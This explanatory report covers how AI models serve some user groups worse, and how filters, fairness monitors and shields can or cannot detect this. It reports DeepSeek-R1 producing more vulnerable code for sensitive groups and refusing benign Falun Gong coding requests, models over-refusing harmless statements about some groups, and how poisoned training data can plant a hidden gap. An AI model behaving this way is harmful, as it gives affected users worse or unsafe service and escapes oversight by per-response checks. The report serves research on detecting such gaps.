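Many organisations compress a trained model so that it needs less memory and computing power. One method, quantization, stores the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) less precisely. Another, pruning, deletes the weights that seem to matter least. A compressed model can keep nearly the same average accuracy while performing noticeably worse for a small group.

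In speech recognition, for example, *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) measures how much time people lose to errors in automatic captions. Deleting half the weights with the pruning method Wanda increased the difference between Black and Asian speakers by 111%. By contrast, distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, mostly narrowed the gap between accents.

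A possible reason is that Wanda removes weights that are small and carry little signal on typical inputs. A weight that helps mainly with an uncommon accent does little on most recordings, so Wanda may remove it. The study proposes this explanation but has not established it.

Results for language models are mixed. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites two direct comparisons in which pruning was riskier than quantization. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), stronger quantization made models' written answers more likely to favour some groups, but the effect was marginal when measured by the probabilities of the answers.

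The same study shows how unpredictable the changes can be. One test measured the difference between groups in how often a Llama model gave a favourable outcome. The difference was 6.1 for the original model. One quantization method reduced it to 0.4, while another increased it to 13.8, even though the second method stored the weights more precisely.

Wu and colleagues compressed three language models with 11 methods and found that the average bias score could stay the same while scores for different groups shifted in opposite directions. Under stronger compression, the models lost a larger proportion of their correct answers about popular subjects than about obscure ones, although they still answered questions about popular subjects more accurately. This suggests that compression does not always destroy rare knowledge first. Developers therefore need to test the compressed version that people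 will use and report the results for each group.

### What the model is told about the user

A gap between users who make the same request can appear only if something else in the model's input differs, such as a name, a dialect or a stored fact. The model can treat these users differently without being instructed to, because it learned in training which words tend to go together.

A chatbot's memory feature can supply these cues by adding facts saved from earlier conversations to the model's input. At the time of Eloundou and colleagues' study, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. For GPT-4o-mini, harmful gender stereotypes were about twice as common when the name came from memory as when it came from "custom instructions", a profile that the user writes. One reason may be that ChatGPT introduced the profile with a warning that it was irrelevant to 99% of requests.

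More detailed memories can affect accuracy. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding that psychologists use with people. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model must choose what he most likely feels, which is joy. The researchers removed questions whose answers might reasonably depend on who is asking. They then added stored user profiles, each in an advantaged version with money and connections and a disadvantaged version without them.

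Six models were significantly more accurate for advantaged users, and one was more accurate for disadvantaged users. The table shows the models with a significant difference:

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.9% | 83.3% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
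| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.8% | 64.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Adding any profile hurt several of these models more than changing the profile from advantaged to disadvantaged. Llama 3.2 90B lost about 20 points with an advantaged profile and fewer than 3 more with a disadvantaged one. Fang and colleagues also read the written reasoning behind some wrong answers and found that most models had given too much weight to irrelevant personal details. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the profiles were deliberately stark.

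The researchers then trained two small models to prefer correct answers that treated the profile as irrelevant. With only 500 training examples, the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users fell from 1.7 to 0.4 points in Qwen3-1.7B. In Gemma-2-2B, a 5.5-point gap favouring advantaged users became a 2.3-point gap favouring disadvantaged users. Both models became slightly worse at following instructions. This is further evidence that preference training can reduce a gap when the examples target it directly.

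Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues for the same group changed models' behaviour in only moderately similar ways. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) concludes that models do not directly connect a user's name or past conversations with explicit descriptions of the same group. Some cues may therefore affect the answer through their own associations, without the model inferring the user's group and applying one fixed bias to it. Researchers can investigate this by examining the model's internal representation of the user.

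The gap recurs whatever route a cue takes, because the model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Responses vary, but they all come from the same learned probabilities. A person who suspects a human adviser of prejudice can try another, but starting a new conversation with the same model and stored profile only samples from those probabilities again. A 3-percentage-point gap in error rates would mean about 30,000 more errors per million requests from the worse-served group.

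### The DeepSeek-R1 case

DeepSeek-R1's insecure code is a well-documented disparity whose cause remains uncertain. CrowdStrike put each of its 121 contexts in the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a user's request. With no context, 19% of programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the context described a control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes the increase as "almost 50%", but it is 43% relative to the baseline, and a customer would get about 8 more vulnerable programs in every 100.

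The language model that graded the code identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person also graded. Its errors could shift the overall rates, but they would create a false difference between contexts only if it graded code from some contexts more harshly.

In a follow-up test, DeepSeek-R1 received a longer request, with several sensitive terms, for a website serving Uyghurs. It built a working site with user accounts and an administrator's page, but the site did not check who was logged in, so anyone could open that page. Every repetition had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. Sites for a football fan club also had flaws, though far less serious ones. The two requests differed in more than the group they mentioned, so this comparison is less exact than the main experiment.

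The model also refused 45% of coding requests for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Before some refusals, it wrote a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning and described the group as sensitive. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable model without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training for compliance gave words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations. Those associations may then have affected coding, an unrelated task. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject causes bad behaviour elsewhere. CrowdStrike acknowledges that it lacks the information to determine the cause.

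CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training an existing Llama model on R1's responses. Its biases were often more extreme than R1's. A model may therefore acquire a disparity from another model's responses, even if its developer didn't intend it to.

The main criticism is about which results CrowdStrike chose to publish. In the Lawfare newsletter *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspects the company of "cherry-picking particularly egregious results". He notes that it published no figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet without the control system, and assumes those figures were lower.

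Choosing the highest result would exaggerate the effect even if the bias were real. If context made no difference and the true rate were 19% throughout, the measured rates would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points for 250 independent programs per context. The highest of the 121 rates would typically be around 25%, so if 27.2% is the highest, much of the 8.2-point rise could be luck. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because rates rose significantly for several sensitive terms, but a full table of results would show whether it does.

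No one seems to have published a repeat of the test on a newer DeepSeek model. The closest evidence concerns a model from another Chinese developer, Alibaba. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US Contractor* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. Code for a US defence contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable. If that is a relative increase, it would raise a 19% baseline to about 23%, roughly half the rise in the Tibet case.

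Gupta and colleagues saw no systematic effect of ordinary developer descriptions on security. They found 916 security issues in 16,117 programs by GPT-OSS-120B, nearly all of low severity. The count per description ranged from 34 to 71, compared with 48 when there was no description. A count of 71 is higher than chance would usually produce if the issues were independent, but they may not be, since one program can contain several. The result does not contradict CrowdStrike's, because the study used a different model and did not test politically sensitive groups.

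### Deliberately planted disparities

CrowdStrike's explanation of the DeepSeek result does not require any intention to harm, but some people read the result as evidence of sabotage. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, said it showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal" against US national security. Uren thinks this claim is not entirely justified on technical grounds.

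Research has shown that someone who can alter a model's training data can deliberately make the model perform worse for a chosen group while leaving its performance for everyone else largely unchanged. If the group is small, the damage would barely change an overall score.

A planted gap and an accidental one can look identical in the model's responses. Telling them apart requires evidence about how the developer made the model, such as records of where the training data came from and who changed it. No such evidence is public for DeepSeek-R1, so the test results can't establish whether the gap was deliberate. Users who receive the insecure code face the same risk either way.

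## Why does a filter that reads one response at a time miss the gap?

A filter can receive exactly the same responses, individually and in total, whether or not a gap exists, because the gap depends on which group got which response. The filter has no record of this, and telling it the group for a single request helps very little. A filter that detects errors can still reduce the harm, but it usually leaves one group worse served than the other, and it may block more of the worse-served group's good answers.

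### Two models with the same responses

Suppose two models receive the same requests from two groups of equal size. The even model makes errors in 6.5% of its responses to each group. The uneven model makes errors in 5% of its responses to group A and 8% of its responses to group B. The errors are of the same kind, so a faulty response looks the same whichever group receives it, and so does a sound one.

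Now put all of the uneven model's responses in one pile, without any group labels. Half of them went to each group, so the share of faulty responses in the pile is

½ × 5% + ½ × 8% = 6.5%

The even model's pile has the same share of faulty responses, and by assumption they look the same in both piles. The two piles therefore have the same statistical distribution, so any given text is equally likely to appear in either.

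A filter that receives only the response must treat responses from both models alike. If it blocks 80% of faulty responses and 1% of sound ones, it will block about 6.1% of the responses from either model. A better classifier or a stricter threshold would change that figure by the same amount for both. Even storing a million responses from each model would not reveal which model is uneven, unless someone also recorded who received each response.

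Many filters also receive the prompt, but this helps little if the prompt contains no identity cue. The cue may be in a stored profile or a system prompt that the developer never passes to the filter. Even if the filter receives the cue, it has the group label for only one case.

The argument fails when one group's bad responses can be recognized from their text. For example, a filter could detect the mockery in some of Claude 3 Opus's refusals to less educated users. Most of the failures described so far are harder to spot. A security flaw looks the same whoever asked for the code. An answer in Spanish does suggest who is asking, but if it omits a voting deadline, the filter can't tell whether the English answer would have included it.

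### One response from a known group

Suppose the filter had more information than real filters do, and could tell both the user's group and whether the response was correct. It must decide whether the model's error rate for that group is 5% or 8%, and both are equally likely beforehand. The best rule is to guess 8% after an error and 5% after a correct response. The probability of guessing right is

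½ × 0.08 + ½ × 0.95 = 0.515

That guess is right 51.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. In general, the best guess from one case is right with a probability of one half plus half the difference between the two error rates. No rule can beat it because there are only two possible observations, and it already picks the likelier explanation for each.

An error is more informative than a correct response. It raises the probability that the group's error rate is 8% from 50% to about 62%, but errors are rare, and a filter that concluded from one error that the group was badly served would still be wrong 38% of the time. A correct response barely changes that probability. Telling the uneven model from the even one is harder still, since their error rates for group B are 8% and 6.5%, and the best guess from one case in that group is right 50.75% of the time.

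Even a very large gap is hard to detect from one response. Claude 3 Opus's accuracy on science questions fell by 26 points for the Iranian user with little schooling. A filter given one answer, already marked right or wrong, would correctly identify which of the two error rates applied in only 63% of cases.

In practice, filters rarely have a reliable sign that a response is wrong. If a filter detects 80% of errors and raises no false alarms, it will flag 4% of responses at the lower error rate and 6.4% at the higher one. Someone who guesses the rate from whether one response was flagged will be right 51.2% of the time. Telling the two rates apart requires many responses.

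### When either answer is acceptable

Some differences between groups involve no recognisable error. When Eloundou and colleagues asked ChatGPT for "ece" projects under the name Anthony, 95% of the responses were about engineering and 5% about early childhood education. Under the name Ashley, the split was about even.

Both readings of the abbreviation are reasonable, so a filter has no grounds to reject either. Which one is right depends on what the user meant. If Ashley and Anthony both study engineering, Ashley gets the wrong kind of project about half the time and Anthony gets it 5% of the time, a gap of roughly 45 points. If they both teach young children, Anthony gets the wrong kind 95% of the time, and he is worse off than Ashley.

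The users would probably see only a misread abbreviation. *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI's summary of the study, says that individual users are unlikely to notice the differences the study found between names, although even rare patterns could be harmful in aggregate.

A more elaborate filter could generate a second response under another name and compare the two, but one pair is still weak evidence. If a model ignored the name and chose each reading half the time, 25% of pairs would by chance give education projects to the woman and engineering projects to the man, which many of the study's human raters considered a harmful stereotype. With ChatGPT's actual shares, the figure is about 48%, so finding one such pair only about doubles the odds that the model is biased.

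Eloundou and colleagues therefore also count the reverse pairs, with engineering for the woman and education for the man, and subtract them. For the model that ignores names, the result is 25% − 25% = 0. For ChatGPT, it is about 45 percentage points (48% − 2%, before rounding). The subtraction works only on rates, which take many responses to estimate.

When researchers first asked a language model to look for harmful stereotypes in responses to different groups, they told it which group had received which response. The model flagged nearly any difference, however trivial. When they swapped the groups, it often flagged the difference again, although the two verdicts contradicted each other. They got better results by hiding the groups. A filter given the user's identity could likewise raise many false alarms about bias.

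### What current filters look for

Developers have not designed the main published filters to look for unequal quality. The 13 categories in OpenAI's moderation service all concern harmful material. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 14 for Llama Guard 3:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes and child exploitation
- defamation, privacy and intellectual property
- indiscriminate weapons, self-harm, hate and sexual content
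- specialized advice, elections and code interpreter abuse

Llama Guard 4 has nearly the same list, which NVIDIA describes as a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium, plus a category for code interpreters.

Two of these categories, elections and specialized advice, cover subjects on which models have given some users worse answers. A filter might block a false voting date under the elections category. It would be less likely to block the typical Spanish answer in de la Fuente and colleagues' study, which stated the basic rule correctly but left out an exception or a deadline.

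Developers can rewrite the category descriptions that Llama Guard receives, so they could add a category for answers that are worse because of the user's background. The filter would still examine only one conversation, with no others to compare it with. Filters with more categories have the same limitation. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 Overview* describes a filter that has 23 categories and works in nine languages, but still labels individual prompts and responses as safe or unsafe.

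### A filter designed for fairness

*Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues, 2027) proposes a filter designed for fairness that uses three language models. The first answers the request, and the second, the judge, checks the answer against 15 ethical guidelines. If the judge finds a violation, the third model, the refiner, rewrites the answer and sends it back to the judge. This repeats until the judge accepts the answer.

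The researchers give the judge only the answer and the guidelines, withholding the prompt and earlier conversation so that they cannot affect its verdict. They derived the guidelines from OpenAI's usage policies and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The guidelines forbid, for example, classifying a person by sensitive attributes, predicting criminal risk from personal characteristics, and degrading a protected group.

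To test the system, Parziale and colleagues began with 360 prompts that referred to people's age, religion, appearance and other traits. A language model rewrote the prompts, up to four times each, to make a biased answer more likely. The researchers kept the 262 that produced a violation, then assigned GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to the three roles in all eight combinations.

The judges recorded between 221 and 1,763 violations, depending on the combination. Every answer eventually passed, one of them after 144 rounds, but this is not independent evidence of success because the loop continued until the judge passed the answer. The violation counts are also a poor guide to how often ordinary answers break the guidelines, because the prompts were selected.

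The results depended heavily on which model was the judge:

| Answering model | Refiner | Violations with Claude as judge | Violations with GPT as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 221 | 675 |
| Claude | GPT | 445 | 1,763 |
| GPT | Claude | 368 | 613 |
| GPT | GPT | 398 | 621 |

GPT recorded 1.6 to 4 times as many violations as Claude when the other two roles were unchanged. Some of the difference may come from longer loops, since a judge that rejects more rewrites has more chances to find violations. Even so, the two models evidently apply the same written guidelines differently.

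A filter that reads one response at a time can catch unfairness that appears in the text. An answer that ranks job applicants by their looks, or calls older workers slow, would break the guidelines no matter who asked for it. In most combinations, violations were concentrated in answers about physical appearance and age.

The judge cannot detect unequal service. Without the question, it cannot work out what an incomplete answer has left out. One guideline forbids output that would "unfairly disadvantage vulnerable individuals or groups", but a judge that has no information about the user cannot apply it to the quality of the answer that user received. Showing the judge the prompt would help it notice omissions but make it somewhat less independent, and it would still have no second answer for comparison.

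The refiner does receive the prompt, including any identity cue. It could therefore introduce its own disparity, for instance by shortening answers more for some users, and the judge would not detect it. Parziale and colleagues measured how many rounds the repairs took but did not compare how useful the repaired answers were to different groups.

### Does a filter that detects errors help?

The best argument for relying on filters, which is partly right, is that a filter can reduce the harm from a disparity without detecting the disparity. For example, a scanner that looks for security flaws in code will find more of them in the worse-served group's code, so that group should benefit most.

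Suppose that a scanner catches 80% of the errors in both groups' code and never blocks sound code. These are invented figures, and they give the following results as a share of all requests:

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before scanning | 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| Responses blocked | 4% | 6.4% | 2.4 points |
| Errors that reach users | 1% | 1.6% | 0.6 points |
| Sound responses that reach users | 95% | 92% | 3 points |

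The scanner stops most errors from reaching users, which narrows the difference between the groups from 3 points to 0.6. Group B benefits more because it started with more errors. But group B's users still receive 1.6 times as many errors as group A's, the same ratio as before.

They also have more of their responses blocked. The scanner doesn't change the share of users who get working code, because it blocks flawed code without replacing it. Getting no answer is much better for someone who would have used the flawed code, but the 3-point gap in sound responses between the two groups remains.

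A developer can narrow the gap by having the model try again after each blocked response. If every new attempt has the same error rate as the first, and the model keeps trying until a response passes, 99.0% of group A and 98.3% of group B end up with sound code. That leaves a gap of about 0.7 points, and group B's remaining disadvantage is mostly extra waiting. In practice, the model is likely to fail again on a request it has already failed, so retries would probably help less than this.

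The calculation also assumes that the scanner works equally well for both groups. If it caught only 60% of group B's errors, 3.2% of that group's responses would contain an undetected error, more than three times group A's 1%. The scanner would have to catch 87.5% of group B's errors to bring that group's rate down to 1%.

A scanner could plausibly detect flaws in code equally well across groups, because it examines the program, and a flaw looks the same in anyone's program. This is less plausible for written answers, because a checker that reads prose may have the same weakness in a dialect or language as the model it checks. The reward models that Mire and colleagues tested had such a weakness in African American Language.

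Code is also easier to check because a program either has a known type of flaw or does not. A similar check on voting answers would need up-to-date official rules for every state. Investment advice often has no agreed answer to check against. A suggestion to open a savings account is harmless by itself, even if the model makes it mainly to women.

An error detector produces the information needed to find the gap, because it blocks 4% of one group's responses and 6.4% of the other's. But the difference is visible only if someone keeps the results and sorts them by group.

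### Filters that make unequal mistakes

The scanner in the example never blocked a sound response, but real filters do, and they may do so more often for one group. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 2% of the sound responses to group A and 4% of those to group B. The share of requests that get a sound response falls from 95% to 93.1% for group A and from 92% to 88.3% for group B, which widens the gap from 3 percentage points to 4.8.

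Developers acknowledge that filters make mistakes. In its information for developers, OpenAI rates its moderation model on a scale where 1 would mean that it flagged all the harmful text and nothing else. The scores range from 0.95 for sexual content to 0.64 for threatening harassment. OpenAI also cautions that the model may have biases, as other language-processing systems do.

Audits of other filters have found large differences between groups. Stranisci and colleagues also compared web sentences about women and men. Llama Guard 3 marked 30.1% of the sentences about women as unsafe and 19.4% of those about men. The gap was 12 percentage points for MD-Judge, a filter from academic researchers, and 14 for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The widest difference was between regions, with Llama Guard flagging 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned people or places from Central America and 6.5% of those about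 Western Europe.

These figures probably overstate the effect of identity, because the sentences differed in other ways. The researchers also ran a filter that flags any sentence containing a word from a list of sexual terms. It flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences, so Llama Guard may have reacted to their sexual vocabulary. The same filter flagged 61.4% of the sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men, so part of the gender gap may have the same cause.

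A sentence can contain sexual vocabulary without being harmful. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of the content that the filters flagged. That figure may be too high for ordinary text, since the researchers picked many of the sentences because the automatic systems disagreed on them. The students disagreed with each other on 15% of the sentences. The audit included no chatbot responses, so it doesn't estimate how many good answers users lose to filters.

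A model's own refusals can have the same effect as a filter's mistakes. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models on four sets of harmful and harmless prompts, including ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about different groups. Llama 3.1-8B refused 8.6% of ToxiGen's harmless statements overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. An earlier Llama model replied to a message from someone who was proud to be Jewish by saying that it could not produce anything that might seem discriminatory.

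Refusal rates vary greatly between models and tests. Qwen2.5-7B refused only 3.3% of ToxiGen's harmless statements, and Llama 3.1-8B refused 0.5% of the prompts in a set drawn from Wikipedia. ToxiGen also doesn't use the same statements for every group, so differences in wording may explain some of the gap between groups.

Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well from hateful requests. Their clearest example is Airavata, a small Indian model, which produced harmful content for 9.0% of hateful prompts about mental disability, compared with 4.2% of hateful prompts overall. This conclusion is less secure than the one about refusals, because the overall rate was below 1% for 18 of the 21 models and depended on which language model graded the responses. One grader put Llama 3.1-8B's rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%, although the two graders agreed almost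 perfectly about what counted as a refusal.

Comparisons between groups are fairer when the requests differ only in the group they name. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as a call for stereotypes about a group, and filled each with the names of 41 groups. They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts, all of which an ideal model would refuse, to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1-70B.

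All three models refused requests about some groups more often than others. Among religions, refusal rates were highest for requests about Jews and Muslims and lowest for requests about Taoists. Among nationalities, they were always near the highest for Mexicans and near the lowest for Americans, Canadians and the French. A model might decline to list stereotypes about Mexicans and then supply a list about the French. All the differences were statistically significant except GPT-4o's differences between genders.

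The wording was the same for every group, so the group's name must have caused these differences. The people at risk here are those the text describes, and the less protected groups are often majorities. But the two audits of refusals suggest that caution about a group can both help and harm its members. Llama 3.1 models refused more of both the hateful requests and the harmless statements about Jewish people. If a developer made such a model less cautious so that it would accept the harmless statements, it might also accept more of the hateful requests.

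## Can a monitor that remembers past requests catch it?

A monitor that remembers past requests can measure a performance gap between groups, which a filter without memory cannot do. To do so, it must record each user's group and whether the response was good. A fairness monitor is a program that uses such records to estimate whether a system treats groups, or similar cases, alike. Most research on fairness monitors concerns systems that approve or reject people, where the outcome is easy to record. With a chatbot, both the group and the outcome are often missing.

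### Counting errors for each group

To compare groups, a monitor needs only two numbers for each one: how many responses the group has received, and what share of them contained errors. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, give a rule for updating a running share after each new outcome:

R_t = (x_t + (t − 1) × R_{t−1}) / t

Here t is the number of responses so far, R_{t−1} is the previous share, and x_t is 1 if the new response contains an error and 0 otherwise. Suppose group B has received 99 responses, 7 of them with errors, and the next one contains an error. The new share is (1 + 7) / 100, or 8%. The monitor can then discard the response. It calculates group A's share the same way and subtracts one share from the other.

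The share describes past responses exactly. The model's underlying error rate, which matters for future users, remains uncertain, so the monitor adds a margin on either side:

margin = √(ln(2/δ) / (2t))

The operator chooses δ, the acceptable probability that the interval misses the true rate. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Halving the margin takes four times as many responses.

This interval is valid at one moment chosen in advance, but a monitor reports continuously. Cano and colleagues point out that an interval with up to a 5% chance of being wrong at each moment will almost certainly be wrong at some point in an endless run. An operator who raises an alarm the first time the interval rules out equal treatment could therefore flag a fair model as unfair.

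The alternative is an interval with a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every moment of the run. It needs a larger margin:

margin = √(1.1 × (2 ln(π ln(t) / √6) + ln(2/δ)) / t)

At 95% confidence, the two formulas give these margins in percentage points:

| Responses from the group | Valid at one moment | Valid at all times |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 | 28.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 9.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
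| 100,000 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The margin for a gap is the sum of the two groups' margins, each calculated with δ = 0.025 to keep the total risk at 5%. If the measured error rates are 5% and 8%, the monitor needs about 9,700 responses per group to rule out a zero gap with an interval valid at one moment, and about 47,000 per group with an interval valid at all times.

Both formulas are conservative when errors are rare, because they must hold for any error rate. A conventional 95% interval based on the standard error would need only about 520 responses per group, but it is approximate and suits a single planned check.

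Monitoring takes very little computation. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built monitors with both kinds of guarantee and tested them on simulated bank loans and college admissions. Each update took less than a millisecond.

In the loan example, the data a monitor needs also depends on the choice of measure. Demographic parity compares how often the bank approves applicants from each group, which the monitor can measure immediately. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who would repay. The bank learns who repays only later, if at all, and may never learn whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

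The simple intervals also assume that the error rate stays fixed. Cano and colleagues describe a process that occasionally switches between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. In the long run, half the tosses are heads, but a monitor that has recorded tosses from only one coin will report a bias with high confidence. A chatbot could produce a similar pattern if an election brought a wave of difficult voting questions. A developer's update can also change the error rate, so the monitor should start a new count after an update.

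*Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) extends monitors to processes with hidden changes of this kind. The method also accepts numerical scores within a fixed range, which would suit graded answers better than a yes-or-no outcome. But the margin is at least three times as wide as the simple one, so the same precision requires at least nine times as many responses. The operator must also know roughly how quickly the process settles into its long-run pattern.

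### Searching for similar cases with different outcomes

Two groups can have the same average while two nearly identical people get opposite decisions. The principle that similar people should receive similar treatment is called individual fairness. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, express it as a rule about any two inputs x and x′, where D(x) is the system's decision on x:

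if distance(x, x′) ≤ a, then distance(D(x), D(x′)) ≤ b

The operator sets the limits a and b and chooses how to measure distance. For example, a bank might treat two applicants as similar if their ages are within a year of each other and their incomes within $1,000. If the bank approves one and rejects the other, it breaks the rule. To catch unequal treatment of men and women, the distance measure must ignore sex, so that a man and a woman with otherwise identical applications count as similar.

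For this test, the researchers' tool, Clemont, stores every input and decision rather than just running counts, because any past applicant might resemble the next one. After each new decision, it searches the record for similar inputs that led to a different result and lists them for a person to examine.

The simplest search compares the new case with every stored one, which gets slower as the record grows. One of Clemont's faster methods divides each feature into bands as wide as the permitted distance, such as one year of age. It looks only at past cases in the same or neighbouring bands, then checks those exactly. Cases in more distant bands exceed the permitted distance, so the method doesn't miss any case within it.

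The researchers tested Clemont on three datasets about people: German Credit (1,000 records), COMPAS (6,200 records of criminal defendants) and Adult (48,800 census records). A search using a standard tree structure took 0.3 to 1.2 milliseconds per decision. Decisions on images with about 150,000 values took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds each, on machines with 256 gigabytes of memory.

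Clemont finds every violation of the rule by design, so the tests measure how often models break the rule. On COMPAS, one baseline model broke it on 1.8% of inputs and another on 55.4%. On Adult, the figures were 0.1% and 23.2%. Models trained to be fair or robust generally broke it less often.

A violation does not establish bias against a group, because any system that approves some people and rejects others can place two similar people on opposite sides of its borderline. Violations become evidence of a group gap only if the worse outcome keeps going to the same group. A clean record does not prove that the system is fair either, since the pair of applicants who would reveal a violation may not have applied yet.

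### Shields that change decisions

A fairness shield is a monitor that can also change decisions to keep a gap between groups within a set limit. The shields that Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) propose in *Fairness Shields* take as input each person's group, the system's recommendation and the penalty for overruling it. They handle a series of known length, such as 100 job applicants.

The shield plans backward from the end of the series. It rules out every final result that would exceed the limit, then finds the least disruptive choice at each earlier step that still leads to an acceptable result. For a limit on the difference in acceptance rates, it needs only four counts, the number of applicants and the number of acceptances in each of the two groups.

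The researchers tested the shields on classifiers trained on the three datasets above and a fourth about bank marketing. Without a shield, the classifiers exceeded the limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity. With a shield, they never exceeded it at the end of the series. With a limit of 10 percentage points, the reported loss of accuracy was at most about 9% for demographic parity but exceeded 50% for equal opportunity on German Credit.

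A tight limit is also harder to meet when a group is small. If only one applicant comes from group B, that group's acceptance rate must be either 0% or 100%, so a shield can meet the limit only by accepting or rejecting nearly everyone in group A.

These shields are deterministic, so the same history always leads to the same action. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) proposes a probabilistic kind and illustrates the difference with online advertising. Two companies bid the same amount for ads on a website, so each should get about half the ads, and any share between 0.4 and 0.6 is acceptable.

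Suppose company A has had 40 of the first 100 ads, and the system picks company B for the next one. A's share would fall to 40/101, or 0.396. A simple deterministic shield shows A's ad instead, which raises the share to 41/101, or 0.406. The shield then does nothing until the share is about to leave the range again, so A can stay close to 0.4 indefinitely.

An energy shield intervenes at random, and more often as the share moves away from the target. In one version, the probability of changing an unhelpful decision is

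4 × (share − 0.5)²

When A's share is 0.4, the shield replaces B's ad with A's 4% of the time, and this rises to 16% at a share of 0.3. It never replaces A's ads while A is behind. A steeper version intervenes 72% of the time at 0.4. Neither version guarantees that the share will stay within the range, but the steeper one is more likely to keep it there.

In the long run, the share of decisions the shield must change depends on how far the system's own choices are from the target. If the system would give A 65% of the ads and the target is 50%, the shield must eventually change about 15% of the decisions. For two groups with separate acceptance rates, the gap between the system's own rates and the target sets an upper limit on that share.

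Cano and colleagues compared energy shields with two of the earlier kinds on COMPAS, Adult and German Credit. The static shield reuses one plan for every 50 decisions, while the dynamic shield makes a new plan for each 50 based on what has happened so far. The limit was 15 percentage points, and the energy shield also had a long-run target of 7.5 points. The averages after 500 decisions were:

| Shield | Decisions changed | Final gap in acceptance rates |
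|---|---|---|
| Energy | 24.7 | 2.6 points |
| Static | 23.5 | 3.6 points |
| Dynamic | 5.9 | 7.2 points |

The energy shield changed about 5% of decisions and left the smallest gap. The dynamic shield changed only about 1%, because it stops intervening once the gap is within the limit.

A shield may reject a well-qualified applicant to balance acceptance rates between groups. Equal acceptance rates also don't guarantee equally good decisions. A system could accept half of each group while choosing carefully in one and almost at random in the other, and a shield for demographic parity would not change its decisions.

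### How far this applies to chatbots

These methods apply most directly when a language model makes yes-or-no decisions. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a platform that uses a language model as a classifier. An auditor who knows the group associated with each query can estimate demographic parity from the answers, without access to the model's internals.

A chatbot's provider may know a user's language or country, but it rarely knows their race or schooling. Without a group label, the monitor can compute only an overall error rate.

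The monitor often lacks data on the outcome too. Refusals are relatively easy to count. If a provider could identify the two groups, it would need about 1,650 responses from each to detect the 7.3-point rise in refusals that Claude 3 Opus showed for foreign users with little schooling. That figure comes from the formula valid for a check at one moment. A security scanner can also mark code as flawed or sound, but incomplete answers about voting are much harder to count automatically.

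A second language model could grade the responses, but its mistakes might hide the gap. Suppose the true error rates are 5% for group A and 8% for group B. If the grader catches 80% of the errors in A's responses but only 50% of those in B's, the monitor will record 4% for both. More data would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong estimate.

Numerical measures of text are easier to collect. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) compared how five models explained decisions about people from different groups in hiring, medical triage, credit and law. All eight measures of the explanations differed significantly between groups. The difference in verbosity was 5.9 times as large for Qwen3 32B as for Llama 3.3 70B. A monitor could track such measures continuously, but a longer explanation is not necessarily better.

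Different groups may also ask different questions. Suppose a model makes errors on 2% of easy requests and 12% of hard ones, whoever is asking. If 30% of group A's requests are hard and 60% of group B's are, the error rates are 5% and 8%. The monitor reports a gap of 3 percentage points even though the model does each task equally well for both groups. Separate counts for easy and hard requests would reveal this, but each count would include fewer responses, so the margins of error would be wider.

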